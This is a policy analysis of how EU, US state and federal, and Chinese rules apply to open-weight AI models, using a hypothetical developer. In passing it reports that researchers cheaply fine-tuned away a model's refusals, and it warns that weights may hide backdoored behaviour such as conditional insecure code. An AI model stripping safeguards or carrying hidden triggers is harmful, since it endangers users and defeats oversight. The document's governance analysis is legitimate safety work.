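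The number of models to test looks manageable, although weak testing capacity is a common objection. Epoch AI's projection implies about 57 new notable models a year above 10^26 operations between 2027 and 2030. CAISI took 22 days to test GLM-5.2, and at that rate three or four teams working continuously could test them all. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is about $1.8 million per model, which is plenty for hacking tests. But CAISI has other work, and developers release many updates. A good test for biological risk also can't be done in three weeks, however many staff CAISI has, because the best novice trial took eight weeks in the laboratory alone. Congress would also have to appropriate the money after authorising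 it.

Critics of recall duties are right that requiring a developer to be able to shut down every copy of its model would amount to a ban on open weights, because no developer can retrieve a file that thousands of people have copied. That objection does not apply to narrower duties. The law could limit the duty to copies the developer controls, as California's vetoed SB 1047 did, and separately let officials order hosting platforms and cloud companies to stop offering a dangerous model. The Kill Switch Act could do some good in that form, though it would not remove copies from private machines.

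A power to hold back weights before publication would protect the public better than a power to recall them. It would probably face a free-speech challenge. Whether weights count as speech is unsettled, and they are a harder case than source code because people can't read them. A hold would have a better chance in court, and do less damage to open developers, if it expired after a fixed period, required officials to publish their reasons, and let the developer appeal to a judge immediately.

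## What laws in force require of open-weight developers

No AI safety law in force in the EU or the US states bans open weights. These laws do impose duties on developers, some of which are hard to meet once the weights are public.

Larch, a hypothetical American company, plans to publish the weights of a general-purpose model in March 2027. It trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations, above both the European and American thresholds, and had $2 billion in revenue last year. Its licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so four laws would apply.

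| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Notify the Commission, appoint an EU representative, test the model and reduce its risks | Publish a risk framework and follow it | The same, and file a disclosure statement | File a disclosure statement; the framework is due from 2028 |
| At release | Have technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data ready | Publish a report on the model, with a summary of risk assessments | The same | The same |
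| After release | Keep assessing and reducing risks, and report serious incidents | Report critical incidents within 15 days | Report them within 72 hours | The same, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| Power over the model itself | The Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it | None | None | None |

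None of these laws would require Larch to get anyone's approval. New York and Illinois forbid it to deploy the model without a disclosure statement on file, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, not the model's safety.

### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU act requires less of most open models than of closed ones. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of these rules, exempts developers of open models from the first two requirements if they publish the weights, describe the model's architecture and use, and release the model under a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution.

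Some well-known open-weight models may not qualify for the exemption because their licences arguably don't allow free use. Z.ai requires the largest cloud companies to pass a security review before they use GLM-5.3 commercially, and Meta restricts some uses of its Llama models. If such conditions rule out free use, a developer could lose the exemption by adding a safety condition to its licence, while a less careful competitor keeps it.

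Larch's licence has no such condition, but the exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, and the act presumes that any model above 10^25 operations does. A recital (an explanatory passage) of the act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, confirms that an open licence is not enough to excuse such a model. Larch therefore has all the ordinary duties and four more, which Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists:

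- test the model, including by attacking it
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track, report and deal with serious incidents
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity

Larch must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Larch may know this when it plans the training run, so the Commission could learn of the model months before anyone can download it.

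### What the Code of Practice adds

The act leaves open how much testing is enough. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted a safety and security chapter that companies can follow to show they comply, although following it isn't conclusive proof. If Larch signs, it has to complete a full assessment before release:

1. Identify the systemic risks, such as help with weapons or hacking, and work out how each could cause harm.
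2. Analyse each risk, with tests of the model and other evidence.
3. Compare the results with criteria for acceptable risk that Larch has set and justified in its own framework.
4. If the risk is unacceptable, add safeguards and start again.

Larch has to confirm its framework at least two weeks before release and send it to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. At the latest, the office would receive it about a week before the weights came out. CAISI needed 22 days just to test GLM-5.2, so a week would not be enough for the office to check Larch's claims independently.

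The Code has no separate rules for open models, but it calls for safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer releases the model. Anthropic's researchers removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400 in computing, so Larch can't rely on refusals to make an unacceptable risk acceptable. It would need to show that its model is safe enough without them.

The Code's security duties, by contrast, end when the developer publishes the weights. They also don't apply to a closed model that is less capable than one people can already download. This exemption makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free, but it means each strong open release reduces what the Code requires of other companies.

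The European Commission lists Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot are not on the list, so most of the companies behind the best-known open models haven't signed. They still have to obey the act, and must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

### A duty that outlasts control

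The developer of a systemic-risk model has to manage the model's risks throughout its life, including after release. Under the Code, Larch has to reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if its safeguards have become materially less effective. With open weights, safeguards could become less effective within days, if someone publishes a copy with refusals removed. If Larch then finds the risk unacceptable, the Code requires it to add safeguards and assess the model again, but it can't add them to copies that other people hold.

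Larch could still do some useful things:

- It could watch public forums, software repositories and reports of attacks for signs of misuse.
- It could warn the makers of exposed software, and help them repair it.
- It could ask hosting platforms to remove dangerous versions and offer users a safer one.
- It could apply what it learns to its next model.

These measures reduce harm, but none restores Larch's control of the model. The duty can reasonably be read as requiring every appropriate step, since Larch can't guarantee how strangers will behave. That reading would be too lenient if it let Larch justify publishing by relying on steps it would take later. The assessment before release should therefore assume that users will remove the safeguards and that later fixes won't reach their copies. If the risk is acceptable only while Larch can monitor the model, Larch should offer it as a hosted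 service.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also order a withdrawal or recall, which would remove Larch's official download but not the other copies. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For Larch, 3 percent would be $60 million. The threat of that fine could influence Larch's decision before release, when the Commission's other powers would be most effective.

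Developers have longer, until 2 August 2027, to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The later deadline applies to DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, which people have been copying since early 2025.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for compute used in the modification at one third of the original model's training compute, which is 10^26 operations for Larch's model.

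Removing GLM-5.3's refusals took about 2,200 chip-hours. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, the total was:

2,200 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 8 × 10^21 operations

That is less than a ten-thousandth of the amount that would make someone the provider of Larch's model. Exempting small modifiers is sensible, since most are like the hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes. But someone who removes a model's refusals to help criminals also has no duties under this part of the act, though they may be breaking other laws.

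The threshold also leaves out some developers who substantially improve a model. Z.ai got all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 from post-training, which typically takes 10 to 20 percent of a model's total compute. If another company improved Larch's model as much using a fifth of the original compute, it could publish a model considerably better at hacking without becoming its provider. The Commission could fix this by also treating a company as the provider when its changes greatly increase a model's dangerous abilities.

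### Three American laws with the same core

The laws in California, New York and Illinois don't distinguish between open and closed models. All three count publishing weights as deployment, so it triggers the same duties as offering the model through an interface. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mentions open source only in a list of groups the state should consult when reviewing its definitions.

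The strongest requirement in these laws is that large developers follow their own published frameworks. If Larch promises in its framework not to publish any weights that testers can turn into a guide for making a pathogen, breaking that promise is illegal. But Larch writes the framework itself, and the laws don't set a maximum level of risk. Larch can also change the framework, and has 30 days to publish the change with a justification. It could apparently relax its rule, publish the weights the next day and justify the change a month later. A legislature could prevent this by making developers announce such changes 30 days before relying on them.

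Larch may publish its risk summary at the same time as the weights, and the federal FRONTIER Act would also allow this. State officials might get an earlier warning, because large developers must send them summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. California's and Illinois's laws also protect safety employees who report a specific and substantial danger, so a whistleblower could alert the state before publication, but the state would have no power under these laws to stop the release.

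**Hacking.** The laws focus on catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal steered Larch's model through an attack on a power company, the attack would apparently fall outside the definition, however much damage it did. But serious attackers will probably steer the model themselves, as Anthropic's researchers did with GLM-5.3.

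**Incident reporting.** Developers must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised changes to them, if someone dies or is injured as a result. A developer would have to report the theft of a closed model if the thief altered it and used it to kill ten people. Larch might not have to report a similar attack using its published model, because the licence allows people to access and change the weights, and the attack would be too small to count as a catastrophe.

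Even when Larch has a duty to report, it may know very little about what happened. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original bill, she said that a developer may describe the limits of its knowledge if an unaffiliated person had modified the model (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The reporting rules in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* don't repeat this, but they allow the developer to amend its report later.

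**Small companies.** A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic report and disclose incidents even if its revenue is below $500 million. But the main penalties in all three laws apply only to developers above that revenue. If Larch earned $400 million instead of $2 billion, it would still have these duties but would not face those penalties for ignoring them. California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might become dangerous and need further legislation.

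### What Illinois adds

Illinois is the first state to require a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier safety and give it access to unredacted documents. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

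The auditor checks whether Larch has followed the law and its own framework. It doesn't have to test whether the model is dangerous or whether the framework is strict enough. The first audit would come at least nine months after Larch's planned release in March 2027, so it could improve Larch's next decision but not this one.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. It is unclear when an open model stops being deployed. Larch stops offering the model if it removes its download page, but other people may run and share copies for decades. Requiring the developer to keep the report for a fixed period after the last official release would be clearer.

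The Illinois definition of deployment excludes giving a model to others primarily to research, develop or evaluate it. This exclusion protects useful testing before release, but it might also exempt a large programme that lets researchers download a model, like the one from which Meta's first LLaMA weights leaked.

### How open release shaped SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, came closest to making developers responsible for altered copies of their models. It required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. That requirement would have made open release impossible if it had applied to every copy. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, therefore amended it so that the requirement covered only models and copies under the developer's control.

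Responsibility for other people's changes to a model was harder to settle. The final bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent the model and modified versions of it from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, and used enough compute, would become the developer of the new version. Otherwise, the original developer would keep its duty of care.

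Removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost less than 1/2,000 of that $10 million, so under SB 1047 Larch would have had to plan for that kind of change. Larch would not have been liable for every misuse, because the bill required it to take reasonable care. That standard had replaced the stricter-sounding "reasonable assurance" in an August 2024 amendment. Reasonable care against a foreseeable and cheap attack would probably include trying the attack before release, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss. Opponents worried that a company can't predict or control everything strangers do with its model, and the bill was weaker on unforeseeable changes, since a developer could have spent years in court over what it should have expected.

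Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection, which didn't concern open weights, was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as less strict. SB 53 contains no shutdown duty, no ban on unreasonably risky releases and no explicit duty of care for modified copies. It also relies on a high compute threshold, so his objection about smaller models applies to it too.

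Similarly, New York's 2025 bill would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act doesn't. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, so a first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For Larch, a first fine would be at most 0.05 percent of a year's revenue.

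Another Californian bill, SB 813, would have encouraged developers to have their AI models certified by giving them a defence against some lawsuits. Under the version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, state-approved private bodies would have certified the models. For an open model, the certifier would have had to decide whether its approval covered altered copies. If it did, the developer could have been protected from claims over versions that nobody had tested.

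### Enforcement and the dispute with Washington

There has been little enforcement so far. The Commission could not impose fines under these rules before August 2026, and New York and Illinois can't act until January 2027. Only California's law has been in force for most of the year, and the state's attorney general does not appear to have announced a penalty against an open-weight developer. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't see how many the state has received. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary of the reports each year.

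The Trump administration opposes separate state AI laws, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and Illinois passed its law anyway. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common state-level model emerging from the three laws (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, reports that Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

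A federal AI law could override the state laws in whole or in part. The states have prepared for this by letting developers meet some requirements through equivalent federal rules. California and New York allow this for incident reports. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it also includes independent audits, so the voluntary White House Accord would not be enough.

### Developers who only upload weights

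The EU act can apply to models that developers give away. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer places a model on the market by supplying it in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. The act's recitals mention direct downloads as one way to do this. A Chinese company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid service therefore appears to be covered, while a hobbyist who uploads a model for fun may not be.

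A foreign company with a systemic-risk model must appoint a representative in the EU even if the model is open. If it refuses, the Commission can fine it, but collecting the money is difficult unless the company has assets or customers in Europe. A company can also exclude the EU from its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European firm that builds the model into a product anyway may count as the model's provider. The firm would be responsible for a model it didn't train, and might not have the information to meet that responsibility.

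The American laws are less certain to apply to a foreign developer that uploads a model. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, which could include a model that New Yorkers download. California's has no comparable clause. In either state, a court would have to decide whether a company with no office or customers there has enough connection to the state to be sued there. Many Chinese open models probably fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations, so the question may not arise for them.

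Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that closed models could face rigorous scrutiny in the EU while equally capable open ones received very little. The act's text mostly avoids this, because systemic-risk models lose the open-source exemption. The gap is more likely to appear in enforcement, between companies that sell a service in Europe and companies that only upload files. In the United States, the three state laws put no duties on platforms that host other companies' models. If a foreign developer ignores those laws, the attorney general can't use them to make the platform remove the weights.

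## Export controls, bans on use and agreements for models that cross borders

Chinese laboratories provide nearly all current open language models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. If Congress passed a strict release law, an attacker in Ohio could still download the Chinese model GLM-5.3. A government that wants to change what people can download has to act on something that crosses a border, such as the weights, the chips used for training, or the answers that foreign developers collect from closed models. It can also restrict who uses foreign models at home, or reach an agreement with the government that oversees their developers.

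Whether a domestic restriction does more good than harm depends heavily on s, the chance that someone else publishes an equally capable model. In the earlier invented example, the restriction did more good than harm only when s was below 0.8. Chinese developers publish models every few months, so s is probably higher than that for any model they can match. The most useful measures are therefore those that lower s.

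### Controls on exporting weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to control exports of model weights. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that a developer would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS would normally have approved exports to 18 partners, including Japan and the UK, and refused them elsewhere. BIS also claimed authority over closed models trained abroad in data centres that used controlled American chips.

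BIS exempted published weights because it judged that the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. A second exemption covered closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each strong open release would have left fewer models under control.

The exemption made sense if the aim was to keep rivals from obtaining secret American weights, since published weights are not secret. It was useless for preventing misuse, and a foreign company caught by the rule could have escaped it by publishing its model. No Chinese developer would have needed to do this, because the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The Trump administration said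 in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so there is no record of how it would have worked.

On 12 June 2026 the government required a licence to export Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched off both models worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The shutdown lasted about 18 days.

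Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out within days of the shutdown. It was much weaker at hacking than Anthropic's model, so the order kept a stronger ability away from foreigners for a while. But customers who needed a replacement could turn to a model that nobody monitors. The order worked only because Anthropic still controlled access. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, it could not have cut off access three days later.

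The order's legal basis is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power is not an export, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. A company that hosts a model could make a similar argument, since the weights never leave its servers.

### Chips, bought or rented

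Chips are easier to control than weights because they are physical, expensive and made by few companies. The United States has restricted sales of its best chips to China for years, but Chinese companies found that they could rent access to them instead. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

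BIS issued a rule on 16 November 2026 to restrict remote access to US AI chips abroad. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips and reports that data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

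Suppose each of the 750 chips can perform 10^15 operations a second and the training software keeps it 40 percent busy:

750 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day

At that rate, the first stage of GLM-5's training, about 6.5 × 10^24 operations, would take roughly eight months. A company could do it but would fall behind competitors with more chips. Post-training that used a fifth as many operations would take only about 50 days, and all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training. The same chips could run more than 90 copies of GLM-5.3. The limit therefore hinders training large new models much more than it hinders making an existing model better at hacking.

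The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS now claims that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, but WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that President Trump has suggested letting Chinese buyers have Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, after newer chips have overtaken them.

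Chip controls give Chinese start-ups another reason to release their weights openly. Webster notes that start-ups short of chips struggle to serve their users while training the next model. If they publish the weights, other companies can serve the models for them. Just Security argues that controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. That argument is about competition. For safety, a delay may be enough if defenders use the time, though the controls don't affect models that people have already downloaded.

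### Action against distillation

Foreign developers can also copy the abilities of American models by distilling them. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* cites Anthropic's report that distillation campaigns by at least three Chinese developers generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April 2026 a White House memo called such activity "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*. In July the president's science adviser said that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, might have run a covert platform for distilling American models.

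The figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, few enough that individual accounts might not stand out from those of busy programmers. Developers of closed models can look for accounts that ask similar questions, share payment details or connect through the same proxy networks. They can also check users' identities before allowing heavy use. Each of these measures makes distillation harder, but a determined developer can still buy access through a middleman in a third country.

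Analysts dispute how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, calls distillation "clearly critical" to DeepSeek's success, because DeepSeek's model often identified itself as ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, since the internet is full of ChatGPT's answers and a model trained on enough web pages could pick up the habit without distillation. In 2025 the House Select Committee on China went further and found it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1.

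If the average answer in these campaigns ran to 2,000 tokens (an assumption), the 16 million exchanges would have yielded 32 billion tokens, about 0.1 percent of the 27 trillion used in the first stage of GLM-5's training. So distillation on this scale can't be the source of most of a model's knowledge. It could matter a great deal in post-training, which uses far fewer, carefully chosen examples and has produced much recent progress. This rough estimate doesn't cover campaigns that Anthropic didn't detect, or the other American developers.

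Stopping distillation would probably lengthen the capability lag but not prevent models like GLM-5.3 from improving, because GLM-5.3 got better at hacking partly through practice, which Z.ai can arrange without using Claude.

### Bans on use and hosting

In July 2026, US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models. The ban would have done little to prevent misuse, because criminals would have ignored it. It would also have stopped Hugging Face from using the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in it suffered that month. Banning American platforms from hosting Chinese open models would do somewhat more to prevent misuse, at least of large models, but foreign hosts could still offer them.

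A ban has a better rationale in supply-chain security, where the worry is about the honest user. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, says that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" into American products. Three separate dangers get mixed together in this debate:

- Data could reach the Chinese authorities. This applies to a customer who sends requests to a service run by a Chinese company. It mostly doesn't apply to one who runs the weights on its own machines, unless the model can send data out through other software.
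- The weights could contain hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code under particular conditions. Running the model privately doesn't remove this danger, and ordinary tests could miss it.
- The model could censor or slant its answers to suit the Chinese government. Users can test for this and retrain the model, though they may not catch everything.

In November 2026, two House committees published a report that relies heavily on the second danger. Uren (2026) finds this part "a bit handwavy" because the committees warn of risks that security evaluations might miss, and any AI system could have such risks. DoorDash, one of the companies they examined, described precautions that are sensible for a model from any country. It told the committees that it treats the model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks model files for tampering, and uses several overlapping safeguards.

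They may not be enough for software that controls a power grid, where one hidden fault could do enormous damage and the operator can afford a more expensive model. The committees' recommendations mostly follow this distinction. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they would ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but other businesses could keep using them. The government already keeps DeepSeek out of civilian agencies' systems.

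Even a narrow ban must define what counts as a Chinese model. Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that Anysphere released its Composer 2 model in March and disclosed only later that it had built it from Moonshot's Kimi. A federal contractor could have used Composer 2 without knowing where the weights came from. No ban can work unless companies have to disclose the base model of anything they sell to the government, and this requirement would add very little burden.

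### Funding an American alternative

The committees spent seven months studying why Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash chose Chinese models. The companies cited performance, cost, speed and flexibility. The committees concluded that no American open model offers the price and performance customers want, and that Beijing is using low prices and wide distribution to make other countries dependent on it. Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab have published open models, but Uren judges them not as good. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere, now owned by SpaceX, told the committees it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

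Among their 12 recommendations is a national initiative for American open-weight models, with four parts:

- public computing power for qualified developers
- shared facilities for testing models
- lawful access to American frontier models for training
- federal agencies as guaranteed customers

The third part would require OpenAI and Anthropic to let American competitors distill their models, which means training on the models' answers. Both accuse Chinese companies of doing this without permission. Uren expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbyists to be horrified, though the two companies might mind less if the government paid for the access and limited it to general skills. A model distilled from a frontier system could also inherit some of its dangerous abilities, so the terms of access would need to exclude dangerous subjects as far as possible.

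The initiative would reduce dependence on China, but attackers could still use Chinese models. If it produced a model stronger than the best Chinese one, attackers could download that too. The shared testing facilities could limit this risk. A government that pays for a model can require it to pass an independent test before publication, even while federal policy exempts other open models from its voluntary testing framework. Developers that accept public money would then face a testing requirement that Congress has not yet managed to put into law.

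### What Beijing has proposed

None of the American measures applies at the point when a Chinese company decides to release a model's weights, but the Chinese government can intervene then. Webster has no doubt that it can block such a release, and infers that officials didn't regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech called for both openness and control, and ended by urging better safeguards against loss of control. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, took this ending as a sign that stronger controls on open releases might follow. Within days, reports emerged that the Ministry of Commerce had been consulting AI companies. According to Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026), the ministry reportedly discussed stopping foreign users from downloading some weights.

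On 16 October the ministry published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. ChinaTalk describes three tests for large models, and a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology of a model that meets any one of them.

| Test | Which Chinese models meet it | Weakness |
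|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations in training | None released by 20 October | Chinese developers are short of chips, so a capable model can stay well below |
| At least 2 trillion weights | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max | A developer can choose a smaller design |
| Among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety | Possibly every leading model | Rankings disagree, and the draft doesn't name one |

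Only the third test would cover GLM-5.3, which has roughly 700 billion weights. A model can also fall under the draft if it was trained on what Chinese law calls "important data". A separate part of the draft covers hacking technology, including software that lets AI write and alter malicious code by itself.

The draft would restrict open release less than its thresholds suggest. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and exports involving open-source development would get automatic licences. *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the state-run Global Times, describes these licences as permission to proceed upon registration. The public could comment until 15 November. Exporters don't need the new licences until a final version takes effect, but they have had to register covered transfers since 16 October.

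The American order of June cut off a hosted service, while the Chinese draft would require a licence for the weights but leave foreigners free to use Chinese models through apps and interfaces. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that China's motive is leverage, since foreign customers stay dependent on a Chinese provider if they use a hosted service rather than run the weights themselves. The newspaper also points out that the draft covers chip design, which carries little risk of misuse. The ministry says it wants to keep AI safe and out of the hands of non-state attackers, and it could easily have both motives.

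The draft has two defects as a safety measure. An automatic licence requires no safety test, so it would not stop any model unless officials later made approval depend on one. The exemption for public technology also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, as ChinaTalk warns, and developers who rush are likely to test less. Even so, a licensing office in Beijing could do more about the next dangerous Chinese model than any American agency, because it could act before the weights are released.

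### Countries that build on Chinese weights

A stricter Chinese policy would protect people from some attackers but leave other people without a supplier of models. When Rakuten launched Japan's largest model in March, its configuration files showed that the company had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The Japanese government had helped pay for the model. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen. In Europe, Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically would only replace one dependency with another.

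If China stopped open releases, these countries would keep every model they had already downloaded. Their hospitals and ministries would notice nothing on the first day, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers lost access at once in June. But the countries would gradually fall behind. If the length of task that the best models can complete keeps doubling every four months, a country that stayed with today's weights would fall behind by a further factor of eight within a year. It could fine-tune the old models, pay a Chinese or American company for access to new ones, or switch to open models from elsewhere, such as Mistral's.

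Dependence on open weights is therefore real, but milder than dependence on a service. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for greater concern. It says wide adoption of Chinese models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage and carries the Party's ideology and the models' security flaws into foreign systems, even if Beijing takes no action. A country that takes this seriously could keep tested copies of the models it relies on, make sure its software can switch between them, and share the cost of training a replacement with other countries in the same position.

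### The US-China dialogue

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough.

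An agreement between the United States and China faces several obstacles. China threatened countermeasures over the new chip rule in the week of the meeting. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen he opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" any time soon. Even the incident channel lacks basic details, such as what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

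Joint testing of open models would be much narrower than a treaty. Nobody has published a plan for it, but it would need at least the following:

- Early access. CAISI and UK AISI could run only a few tests on Kimi K3 before its weights came out. They would need better access and about a month.
- Tests that each side is willing to share. A government that hands over its best hacking test may reveal flaws it was keeping for its own use. Each country could run its own private tests and exchange only the results.
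- An agreed level of danger, and an agreed delay if a model reaches it.
- Proof that the published model is the one that was tested. The developer could give both governments a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight.

Open models are a good starting point for an agreement between the United States and China because cheating would be hard to hide. If a Chinese laboratory reported that a model was harmless, American testers could download it on the day of release and check. They couldn't do this with a closed model if its developer refused access. The two countries could begin without sharing secrets by running the same tests on GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss-120b and comparing the results.

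Biology is probably the easiest subject for an agreement between the United States and China. A contagious pathogen released by a cult would kill people in both countries, and neither government gains if a freely downloadable model makes that more likely. China says its draft export rules are a response to the misuse of AI by non-state actors, which is close to what worries American officials. Hacking is probably a harder subject because both governments hack other countries, so each has reasons to want strong hacking models and to hide how strong they are.

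Testing whether a model can help weaponise a virus would be harder than testing whether it can help with hacking. A detailed set of questions about weaponising a virus is dangerous to share, and a proper trial with novices takes months. The two sides might therefore agree on a method and tell each other only whether a model passed. Each would still suspect the other of using the delay to catch up, or of exempting its own military laboratories. Testing published models can't resolve the second suspicion, but it doesn't need to, because the purpose is to keep dangerous weights away from everyone else.

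An agreement between two governments could lower s further than any restriction one country imposes alone, because for now it would cover almost all the developers that can publish a model near the frontier. It wouldn't bind Mistral or a future developer in a third country.
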